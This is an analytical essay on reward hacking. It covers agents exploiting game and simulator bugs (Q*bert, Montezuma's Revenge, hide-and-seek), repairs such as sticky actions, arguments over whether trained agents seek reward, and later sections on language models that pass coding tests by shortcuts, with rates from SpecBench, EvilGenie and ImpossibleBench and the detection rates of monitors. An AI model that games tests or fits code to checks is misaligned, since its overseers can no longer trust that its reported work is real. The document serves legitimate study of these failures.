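Once researchers have found a bug, they can patch it and rerun the policy to see how much of the score depended on the bug. If they only suspect a bug, they can change something that should not matter to a competent player and see whether the score drops.

Atari researchers first tried to fix determinism, which meant that the same button presses always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit it. The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the screens that followed. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because the game was deterministic, one attempt was enough to learn exactly how much reward a sequence would earn. The Brute never learns to react to the screen, yet under an earlier protocol it beat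 the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames in five games, with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores over the last 100 training episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
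| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed. On deterministic scores alone, the Brute would have looked about twice as good as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders.

Sticky actions disrupt exploits that need exact timing, with very little effect on ordinary play. On each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, which delays a new action by a third of a frame on average. If an exploit needs 20 changes of action, each on one exact frame, all of them arrive on time with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Other kinds of noise disturb play more. If the environment sometimes substituted a random action, Q\*bert would occasionally hop off the pyramid even when the agent had chosen a safe move. With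 sticky actions, the agent can cancel a dangerous move by sending "do nothing" before the next hop begins.

Testing with sticky actions detects only exploits that depend on exact timing. Mhammedi and Cohan had sticky actions switched on when their search found the platform glitch in Montezuma's Revenge. To exploit the glitch, the agent repeatedly jumps from a rope and walks back to a key, and a delay of a frame or two rarely disrupts either move.

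A drop in score does not prove that the agent was exploiting a bug. In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution*, O'Connor, Nash and colleagues (2025) evolved very small policies without any randomness, in 50 runs for each of six settings. When they retested the policies with sticky actions, the mean scores fell by between 52% and 77%. They call the decline limited and the policies robust, which is hard to accept. They also report outperforming DQN, but they list DQN at 1,449.7, and none of the six means with sticky actions is above 1,006.1. The policies had probably fitted themselves to one exact course of the game, a weakness that can arise without any bug in Space Invaders.

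### Random starts and current practice

An older remedy is to begin each episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions. *Go-Explore* (2019) explains that this defeats a single memorised sequence, but that the game remains deterministic after those actions. According to Machado and colleagues, the idle frames have no effect in Freeway, and random starts still let an agent exploit bugs through a perfectly timed sequence, as in Q\*bert. They credit Ziyu Wang for the Q\*bert information and do not describe the bug. Their paper appeared in 2017, so somebody knew of an exploitable bug in Q\*bert before Chrabaszcz and colleagues published the one they found.

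Changing the random seed is an even weaker test. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from gameplay videos, reports that seeds do not substantially alter the opening of most ALE games. The benchmark therefore uses starts created by hand, for instance by writing to the console's memory in River Raid or replaying human actions in Enduro. These starts are a better test because a policy that knows only one route has to handle a position it has not seen, but they would still not expose a bug that the agent can reach from anywhere. *STORI* (2025) goes further by modifying the games, including Breakout and Gopher, so that researchers can control how and when the rules become random.

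Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows the full recommendation of Machado and colleagues on 57 games: sticky actions with probability 0.25, episodes that end only when the game is over, and all 18 actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) does the same, and notes that most work with sticky actions still gives the agent only the actions each game needs, which should make the problem easier. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses sticky actions but reports doubling the action repeat, so each decision lasted 16 frames. An agent that decides fewer than four times a second is less likely to find a bug that needs quick reactions, and its scores are not comparable with those of agents that decide fifteen times a second.

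*AtariBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on Atari games, switches sticky actions off to remove randomness. This is defensible because a model that plays a few games without training on them cannot search for a sequence of actions that happens to work. The objection to deterministic play would apply again if somebody trained a model on the benchmark.

### Changing the physics

The equivalent in a simulator is to vary the masses, friction and motor strengths from one episode to the next. Researchers who train robots in simulation often do this so that the policy will work on a real robot whose exact properties they don't know. It also discourages exploits that depend on one particular setting, though less than one might expect.

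Suppose an exploit returns $H$ in a fraction $q$ of the simulated worlds and $L$ in the rest, while honest behaviour returns $B$ in all of them. Training still favours the exploit if

$$qH + (1-q)L > B.$$

If a failed cartwheel earns nothing, the half-cheetah's cartwheel, worth roughly 50,000, beats a run worth 10,000 on average when it works in more than 20% of the worlds. By the same calculation, a Q\*bert loop worth about 980,000 points would beat the same method's next-best run on average even if it worked in only 1.5% of episodes. Randomization therefore removes fragile exploits with modest rewards, but an exploit with a very high reward can survive considerable randomization. Reporting results from the worst worlds as well as the average would reveal its failures.

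Randomization also does not protect against errors that all the simulated worlds share. If the engine omits a term from its contact calculation, that term is missing at every friction value. Varying the task leaves the physics unchanged. Mhammedi and Cohan moved the doors, nails and targets in their MuJoCo tasks between episodes, which stops a policy from memorizing one sequence of movements. Their policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts, but a policy that relied on faulty contact between hand and hammer could have done just as well.

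Running a policy in a second physics engine can expose exploits that depend on errors only the first engine makes. Almost any policy loses some of its score in the move, because the engines also differ in harmless ways, so it makes sense to compare the suspicious policy with an ordinary one. If a plain running gait keeps 80% of its score in the new engine and the suspicious gait keeps 15%, the suspicious gait probably relies on an error in the first engine. The test would miss an exploit that depends on a simplification both engines share, such as rigid bodies or the absence of air.

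An experiment with real hardware shows how much a policy that exploits no bugs can lose from a tiny change. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that watches a screen through a camera and moves an Atari joystick. They trained policies for six hours on each of six games, then tested them on a second robot built to the same design. The policies did measurably worse in all six. In Pong, the paddle moved toward the ball but kept missing it by a small margin. When the agent continued learning on the second robot in two of the games, its performance improved.

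Playing this way would prevent many exploits that depend on exact frames, because the joystick responds about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, after a change on the screen. It would not remove a bug in a game, such as the Q\*bert loop, because the game still runs in ALE. The setup also makes detector errors possible, because the agent learns its reward by reading coded markers that the device draws beside the game. A real robot arm pushing a real box has no simulator to exploit, but the remaining software, such as the code that decides whether the box has arrived, can still be wrong.

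### Four kinds of repair

Once researchers have found an exploit, they can correct the program, end the episode when the behaviour occurs, subtract a penalty, or withhold the reward. The last three need code that recognises the behaviour, and they differ in how well it must do so.

In the invented coin game, honest play earns 2 points a step, the corner coin that fails to vanish earns 10, and an episode lasts 25,000 steps. Let $d$ be the share of improper collections that the detector catches. If the code withholds the reward for those, the corner still yields an average of $10(1-d)$ points a step, which is better than honest play until $d$ reaches 80%. If the code instead subtracts $c$ points for each one caught, the corner yields $10 - dc$ a step. If the code ends the episode at the first one caught, the agent collects about $10/d$ points in the corner and then nothing.

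| Repair | Share the detector must catch | Honest play, if the detector wrongly fires on 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the program | No detector | Unaffected |
| Withhold the reward | More than 80% | Loses 1% of its reward |
| Penalty of 80 points | More than 10% | Falls from 2 points a step to 1.2 |
| End the episode | More than 0.02% | Lasts 100 steps on average instead of 25,000 |

(With a discount factor of 0.99, the last share rises to about 4%, because the learner cares less about the steps it would lose.)

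A harsher response can work with a weaker detector, but false alarms then do more harm. Ending the episode suits conditions that are easy to recognise. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, Mhammedi and Cohan's code treats the robot as lost if its torso is lower than 0.2 or upside down, even if the robot reaches the goal in that same step. Withholding the reward suits less clear signs of an exploit, where the detector will often be wrong.

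Ending episodes early can have side effects. Many Atari researchers have ended training episodes whenever the player loses a life, to teach the agent to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues advise against this, partly because others had found that it can make agents perform worse. In a task where the agent mostly loses points, it can even benefit from ending the episode early. For example, a hider in plain view with 100 steps left expects to lose 100 points, and it would avoid that loss by taking any action that ended the episode.

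### The case for repairing the dynamics

The main argument for correcting the program is that doing so requires no detector. A detector catches the versions of the exploit its author anticipated, and training then favours the versions it misses. If one way of collecting the coin triggers the penalty half as often as another, the policy drifts toward it and $d$ falls, so a penalty that was large enough for the old behaviour may be too small for the new one. Once the program is corrected so that the coin vanishes when collected, no policy can collect it twice, whichever algorithm trained it.

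Fixing the program also avoids filling the reward function with exceptions for known bugs, which make the function harder to read and later mistakes harder to notice. A penalty makes more sense when the dynamics work as intended but the objective was incomplete, as with the hiders that ran out of the arena.

Researchers who train the agents often cannot fix the program. Those who use Atari games work with old cartridge code they did not write, and a patch can cause new problems, as it did with the Pitfall! timer. A patched game also differs from the one on which human scores were recorded. Researchers may also be wrong about what is a bug. For example, a patch that stopped the key from returning in Montezuma's Revenge would make some levels impossible to finish.

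Repairs also make new results hard to compare with earlier ones. When sticky actions became the standard, Ecoffet and colleagues excluded all work tested only with random starts from their comparison of the best scores to date. They cite substantial evidence that sticky actions lower scores. On Pitfall!, some algorithms had scored points without sticky actions, but none had previously scored above zero with them. Comparing old and new scores directly would have made progress look like decline.

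The remedy is to give the repaired environment a new version number and rerun the older agents in it. This takes a lot of computation, since one repetition of one agent on 60 games, at 200 million frames each, amounts to more than six years of play at normal speed. Machado and colleagues suggest that this burden is one reason researchers went on comparing scores from different protocols. A small repair that affects only the highest scores may not be worth that much computation, and a note that some scores include the exploit would be enough.

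### Why repairs come in series

Training settles on the most rewarding behaviour it has found, so when researchers repair one exploit, agents turn to the next best. After researchers closed the shield loop, for example, the StarCraft agents left the battlefield. A repair can also make agents better at the game, which lets them reach parts of the program that nobody has tested.

In 2026, after years of research on Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan described a platform glitch in the game as previously undocumented, although it occurs in a room that every level contains.

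Each of the tests above can reveal a particular dependence, but they cannot show that no exploit remains, because a policy that passes them all may rely on something that none of them changed. A complete check would have to cover every state the program can reach. The Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, but that memory can hold $2^{1024}$ different values, a number with 309 digits. A game uses a tiny part of that range, and nobody knows in advance which part.

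A mathematical proof could in principle cover all of the program's code at once, but it would have to compare the code with a complete description of the intended game, P\*, which designers rarely write down. Proving a single property, such as "the score never rises while the level is complete", may be feasible, but would guarantee only that property.

### Agents as game testers

If agents find faults that their designers missed, developers can use them to look for faults on purpose. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same tendency is useful in scientific research if people define the objective carefully and verify the results.

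The Brute was a tester of this kind. Machado and colleagues built it to exploit one suspected weakness as hard as possible, without expecting it to play well in any useful sense. They ran it before and after the repair and used the fall in its score as evidence that the repair worked. The same procedure would suit other repairs. For example, a developer who has fixed a scoring loop could train an agent from a policy that already exploits the loop and see whether it recovers the lost points some other way.

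Mhammedi and Cohan's search would suit bug testing because it needs no trained policy, though they did not design it for that purpose. Each search in Montezuma's Revenge took up to 400 million frames, while training a policy on the results of ten searches took 15 to 20 billion frames. A tester can stop after the search, because a saved state and a list of button presses are enough to reproduce a bug. The search must favor unfamiliar screens, though. When the researchers instead chose winners at random among the surviving copies, the search did not finish the first level.

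A search that prioritizes points, as this one does, stays with the first endless loop it finds, so testers must block each loop before they can look for the next. It also misses bugs that lower the score, such as the score rollover. Finding those requires a search that seeks variety regardless of score.

The harder part is recognising a bug once the search has reached it, since the reward goes up whether the agent is exploiting a bug or playing as intended. One method is to have the program check at every step that certain conditions hold, for example that a key disappears only when a door opens, or that every ramp stays inside the arena. Such checks are easy to get slightly wrong. In their robot-hand tasks, Mhammedi and Cohan had to list exactly which surfaces counted as the hand and which as the object, or the code might have counted a hand resting on the table as a successful grasp.

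Faults can also be found without a list of conditions, by comparing two computations that should agree. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) used two search procedures to count how many different situations a player can reach in each game. In a deterministic game, the two counts should match. They matched in 93 of 103 games and differed in ten, noticeably so in Pitfall II and Space War. The paper used a version of ALE with a patch that had already fixed most problems with determinism, and it attributes those earlier problems to a mixture of bugs and the complexity of emulation. The search procedures were not designed to find faults, but their disagreement showed that some remained in software researchers had used for almost a decade. It did not show where in the code they were.

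## What bug exploitation does and does not show about optimizers

People usually retell the story of the Q\*bert loop because it seems to show something about optimizers in general, meaning any procedure that searches for whatever scores highest. They tend to draw three conclusions from it without separating them: that a correctly computed reward does not guarantee the behaviour its designer intended, that an agent can exploit a bug without any motive to cheat, and that a programmed reward cannot reveal when an agent is exploiting it. These conclusions rest on different premises, and the cases do not support them equally well.

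### A correctly computed reward does not secure intended behaviour

The argument has three premises:

1. The reward code returns what its specification says for the state the environment is in.
2. Training raises the return under the software's actual dynamics P. The dynamics the designer believed in, P\*, have no influence on it.
3. Some policy earns more than competent play under P and less than competent play under P\*, and training can find it.

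One clear case is enough to show that a correct reward does not guarantee good behaviour, but it does not show how often one leads to bad behaviour. Most of the Q\*bert runs that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report reached ordinary scores with the same reward as the famous run that exploited a bug.

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that Q\*bert teaches nothing new. The researchers wanted an agent that plays well, and they rewarded the score only because a high score usually accompanies good play. On this view, Q\*bert is the same kind of problem as CoastRunners, where the designers rewarded a stand-in for racing, and the remedy is to reward the real aim.

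A study of human judgments of play gives the critic some support. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on human judgments instead of the game's score. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which do not lower the score, and the resulting agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The judgments differed from the score in these games even though no bug was involved. In Pong, though, points decide who wins, so the score matched the game's aim better than the judgments did.

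Hide-and-seek tests the objection more directly, because its reward is the win condition. The hiders earn points for staying out of sight, which is simply what it means to hide successfully. Baker and colleagues' hiders nevertheless learned to push ramps through the wall of the arena. Suppose the wall had been solid, the ramp had stayed in its corner, and the seekers had used it to enter the fort after 40 scored steps. The same policy would then have scored 40 − 104 = −64 instead of the full 144. The reward named the right goal and the code computed it correctly, and the behaviour still depended on a leaky wall. (Box surfing is weaker evidence here, since it broke none of the world's rules.)

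The critic can reply that the researchers wanted hiding by fair means, and that the reward left out the fairness condition. But to include that condition, the reward would have to list the program's faults before anybody had found them. A critic who makes this reply therefore accepts the claim the objection was meant to refute, which is that writing down the right goal is not enough.

The objection is partly right. Many unwanted behaviours do come from badly chosen rewards, and the Q\*bert exploit is a poor reason to spend less effort on choosing them. But a reviewer who read only the reward code for Q\*bert or hide-and-seek would have found nothing to correct.

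### Exploiting a bug needs no motive to cheat

Cheating, in the ordinary sense, means breaking a rule that one knows about. The argument that bug exploitation does not require it runs as follows:

1. A learning update uses the observations, actions and rewards that training has produced, and no other information about the environment.
2. A fault and a deliberate rule can produce identical observations and rewards, as in the two coin games whose programmers differ only in what they meant.
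3. The update therefore strengthens a rewarded behaviour equally in both cases.

An exploit alone is therefore no evidence about whether the agent knew of a rule or meant to break one. The premises describe how training updates the network, and they don't settle what a trained network may come to represent.

An experiment with electronic circuits shows how little an optimizer needs. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, without using capacitors. There was no simulator. A computer ran an evolutionary algorithm and set the switches on a real circuit board, which connected ten transistors in whatever pattern the algorithm proposed. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Instruments measured the output twenty times over two milliseconds, and each circuit received the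 score

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the strength of the signal, $f$ its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 cycles a second a circuit earned only $a$, because the designers did not want to reward hum from the 50-cycle mains supply.

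A network of transistors almost never oscillates by chance, so evolution had nothing to build on when Layzell rewarded only oscillation. As a compromise, he rewarded any strong output, even noise.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the researchers examined them. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals' frequency drifted, but it was steady enough over two milliseconds to score well.

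A made-up example shows how that could happen. The constant $k$ is set so that the target frequency is worth 3 points. If $a$ is measured in volts, a perfect oscillator at 0.1 volts earns 3.1. A circuit that passes on a radio signal at 20,000 cycles a second and 0.03 volts, and whose lowest frequency is 90% of its highest, earns 0.03 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.19, about 70% as much. The formula has no term for where the signal came from. The designers had foreseen one outside source, the mains, and excluded it.

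This was not a bug exploit in the sense used so far, because physics has no code that could contain a bug. The scoring formula worked as intended, but the designers had wrongly assumed that the board was isolated from its surroundings. Other circuits from the same line of research also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

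Bird and Layzell regard the evolved radio as a rare case of a device building its own new sensor. They argue that a simulation could hardly produce one, because the experimenter decides in advance which interactions between device and surroundings exist. That is surely right for radio waves, which a device can't receive in a simulator that doesn't model them. But a simulator also contains interactions that nobody decided on, such as the one in Q*bert between a completed pyramid and a player who keeps hopping.

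Nobody would attribute a motive to ten transistors or to the routine that set their switches. The serious objection is that larger trained systems are different, because an agent that has received reward millions of times might come to want it, and its exploits would then have a motive.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

The best-known argument against that picture is Alex Turner's. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not, in general, make reward what an agent primarily values. His example is a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin:

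1. At the moment of the reward, the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin.
2. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these concern rubbish.
3. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But nothing has ever strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by comparing training to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that care only about it. He allows that agents may value reward to a lesser degree. He later added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment. PPO, which trained the hide-and-seek agents, is one such method.

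Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the essay that he expected policies that choose actions for their expected reward to outperform policies that try to complete the task once a system understands its situation well, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policies. Training would favour policies that try to complete the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like learning systems, suggested the softer claim that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees more broadly and thinks reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

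Bugs bear on Christiano's condition because they make reward diverge from the task during training. In Q\*bert, an agent disposed to finish pyramids would earn less reward than one that stays on the finished pyramid. Training can therefore select against doing the task, but this does not show that it selects for wanting reward, because "keep hopping when the cubes blink" and "do whatever earns reward" produce the same moves in that game. Distinguishing the two would require giving the agent a choice of the kind Turner describes.

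The Q\*bert policy looks more like a routine than a search for reward, since it could do little else when the loop did not start. That may only reflect its lack of skill. The network also received only pictures while playing. The game prints its score on the screen, however, and Ibarz and colleagues blacked out that part of the picture in their experiments to prevent the reward from being inferred from it.

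By contrast, the half-cheetah that learned to cartwheel used a PETS planner, which searches for actions with high predicted reward. Turner's claim covers only model-free methods, so it does not apply here. Agents have therefore exploited simulators and games both with and without an explicit search for reward.

Even the PETS planner had no motive to cheat. It ranked plans by predicted reward, and no part of it marked plans as fair or unfair. Trying to get reward is different from trying to break a rule, which requires some representation of the rule.

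### A programmed reward cannot expose its own exploits

To detect an exploit from numbers alone, a researcher needs a measure that the exploit does not raise. In most game experiments, the training reward and the published score come from the same line of code, so an exploit raises both and leaves no conflicting results within the experiment.

With a learned reward model, something can disagree. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A network predicted a reward $\hat r$ for each observation $o$, and the researchers fitted it to judgments about pairs of clips, on the assumption that a judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

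$$\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_{o \,\in\, \text{clip } i} \hat r(o).$$

A clip with a predicted total of 2 should be preferred to a clip with a total of 1 about 73% of the time. Training used at most 6,800 such judgments, covering less than 1% of what the agent did.

Normally, new judgments kept arriving while the agent trained. The researchers also froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing judgments. The researchers' plots show predicted reward rising as the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the model overrated, partly because its timing of rewards was imprecise. The researchers could detect this because they had kept the game's score as a separate check.

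The table compares the two situations. The figures for the learned model are invented because the published result is a plot. The Q\*bert figures assume an agent that doesn't exploit the bug and clears four pyramids at 3,625 points each.

| Quantity | Earlier agent | Later agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward model** | | | |
| Predicted reward, used for training | 100 | 400 | 4 times higher |
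| Game score, kept aside | 3,000 | 300 | 10 times lower |
| **Q\*bert with its bug** | | | |
| Game score, used for training | 14,500 | 981,000 | 68 times higher |
| Game score, used for evaluation | 14,500 | 981,000 | 68 times higher |
| Pyramids completed, seldom recorded | 4 | 1 | 4 times lower |

A reader who sees both rows for the learned model knows that something is wrong. In Q\*bert, the rows that researchers normally publish agree perfectly, and the exploit shows up only in a row that somebody had to think of counting.

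"Cannot" is too strong if it means that nobody can find the exploit, since a patched game or a recording can reveal it. A learned reward model's exploits don't show up in its own predictions either. In the experiments with a frozen reward model, the predicted reward rose as it would have for real progress, and the game score revealed the problem. Outside games, people often want a model of human preferences because no score exists, so there may be no separate measure to check it against. Finding an exploit therefore depends on having an independent measure, whichever kind of reward is used. People who train on a learned reward usually know it is an approximation and look for another measure, while people who train on a game's score tend to think it is already the true value.

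A learned reward can also share a fault with the game score. Most of the judgments in the Atari experiments came from a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. If an agent had shown that program the Q\*bert loop, a 25-step clip would have contained about 980 points, far more than a typical clip of ordinary play, and the model would have learned to reward the bug.

### How learned rewards fail under heavy optimization

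Later work on language models has measured how a learned reward fails as optimization continues, a pattern called overoptimization. Researchers use a large reward model as the "gold" judge in place of people, train smaller models to imitate its preferences, and optimize a policy against the smaller models. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of $K$, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and later levels off or falls.

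Aouad and colleagues ask how this depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, behind the learned reward. They prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term reflects selection. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a $K$ of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, which limits the gain to about 3.7σ. The second term reflects information, because an optimizer cannot reliably pick out good answers if the comparisons provide no information about them. When $pM$ is 1,000, the limit is about 3.9σ. With a thousand times as many comparisons, it is only 5.4σ. The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root-of-logarithm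 form fitted the results well.

For a learned reward, a designer has a rough idea of when to stop optimizing, since $K$ should grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. No comparable rule exists for a bug, because the payoff of the Q\*bert loop does not depend on how much anyone knows about good play, and an agent that starts from random parameters has no sensible starting policy to stay close to.

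Optimizing a flawed reward does not always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is always too high by the same amount. Such a reward still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimization selects. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that found other patterns, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement. A true score that has not yet fallen is therefore weak reassurance.

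Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only when they froze the reward model, and they concluded that fresh human judgments prevent such exploits in Atari games. This approach seems to work less well for language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises results in which repeated retraining on new feedback slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

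### Language models that earn reward by passing tests

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and in many of these tasks a program computes the reward by running tests and counting how many pass. This reward is more like a game score than the output of a learned reward model, because it is exact and repeatable and comes from software that may contain mistakes.

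The three questions about rewards and environments also help classify these failures. If the tests are correct but cover too little, the specification doesn't fully capture the aim. If a test requires a wrong answer, the detector is at fault. If the model can change the files that determine whether it has passed, the environment allows something its designer didn't plan for.

| | Game score | Learned reward model | Test suite |
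|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the reward | The game's own program | A network fitted to human preferences | A program that runs the submitted code |
| Usual source of an exploit | A fault in the game or simulator | Errors far from the judged examples | Gaps or mistakes in the tests |
| Independent check | Rarely at hand: a patched game, a recording, a count of events | Fresh judgments, or a score kept aside | Hidden tests, or somebody reading the code |
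| Usual repair | Correct the program | Collect more judgments | Add or correct tests |

Coding tasks have an advantage over Atari games because researchers can hide some of the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The coding agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. The researchers hide a second set of tests that combine the same features as a user would. They call the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate the reward hacking gap. A program that passes all 59 visible tests and 56 of 93 hidden ones has a gap of about 40 percentage points.

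Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gaps were often large, and Claude Code's gap averaged 43 to 48 points under each of three ways of organising the work. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Models with higher general test scores had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

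Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the tests. A programmer who honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together would produce the same gap. The researchers did find deliberate exploits among the failures, but the gap alone does not distinguish them from bad engineering.

A narrower measurement gives much lower rates. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems, hid some of the tests, and had people review every submission that an automatic check flagged. On the 145 problems with sound tests, 0.7% of submissions from OpenAI's Codex, 2.1% from Claude Code and none from Google's Gemini were fitted to the particular tests rather than to the problem. On the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, the counts were four, three and two submissions (44%,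 33% and 22%). Nine problems is a very small sample, but the increase makes sense, because on some of them a legitimate solution had almost no chance of passing and an exploit was the only way to pass.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task and told language models to follow the written task. An honest solution therefore always fails, so every pass is a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set built from real software repairs, and 54% in another set where the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with a single altered test, it passed 2.9%.

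These results are for models from 2025, and the trend since then is unclear. In May 2026, Gabor and colleagues extended their study to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant change over time overall, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that because the set of problems was fixed, the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks.

All three benchmarks test finished models, so they show that models take such routes, but not that rewards for passing tests during training taught them to. In the game cases, the researchers watched the reward produce the behaviour as the agents trained.

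### Models that can recognise an unintended route

Unlike the Q\*bert network, a language model receives its task in words, which matters for the question of motive. It can compare what somebody asked for with what the tests accept, and it can often report that the two conflict.

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 took a shortcut in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which included an instruction to stop and explain if the tests conflicted with the task. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. In another experiment, on the software-repair tasks, the models could end the attempt by reporting an error in the task. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

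GPT-5 took fewer shortcuts when the prompt invited it to report errors. No written instruction could have had this effect on the Q\*bert agent. The drop does not prove that GPT-5 had recognised every shortcut it took without the invitation, because the invitation also hints that there may be errors. But a model that reports a conflict between the tests and the description when it has the chance must be able to detect it, at least in those cases. If such a model takes the shortcut anyway, ignorance of the rule no longer explains its behaviour. That comes closer to cheating, though a loose prompt can also leave it unclear whether the tests or the description should take priority.

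If reward depends only on passing tests, the learning update still strengthens a shortcut by the same amount whether or not the language model knew it was a shortcut. Turner's argument is also harder to apply to language models. A game-playing network begins with no concept of reward for an update to strengthen, but a language model has read a great deal about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning starts. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

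Rewarding only passes could even remove a model's habit of reporting errors. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, and a second model reads each attempt and cancels the reward for any shortcut it detects. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 42% to 65% of the shortcuts on the software-repair tasks. At those rates, a shortcut on an impossible task still earns between 0.35 and 0.58 points on average, while an honest report earns nothing. Rewarding a report with 0.6 points would make reporting the better choice. But if the training code cannot distinguish faulty tasks from sound ones, it has to reward every report, and a model that solves fewer than 60% of the sound tasks would then earn most by reporting all of them.
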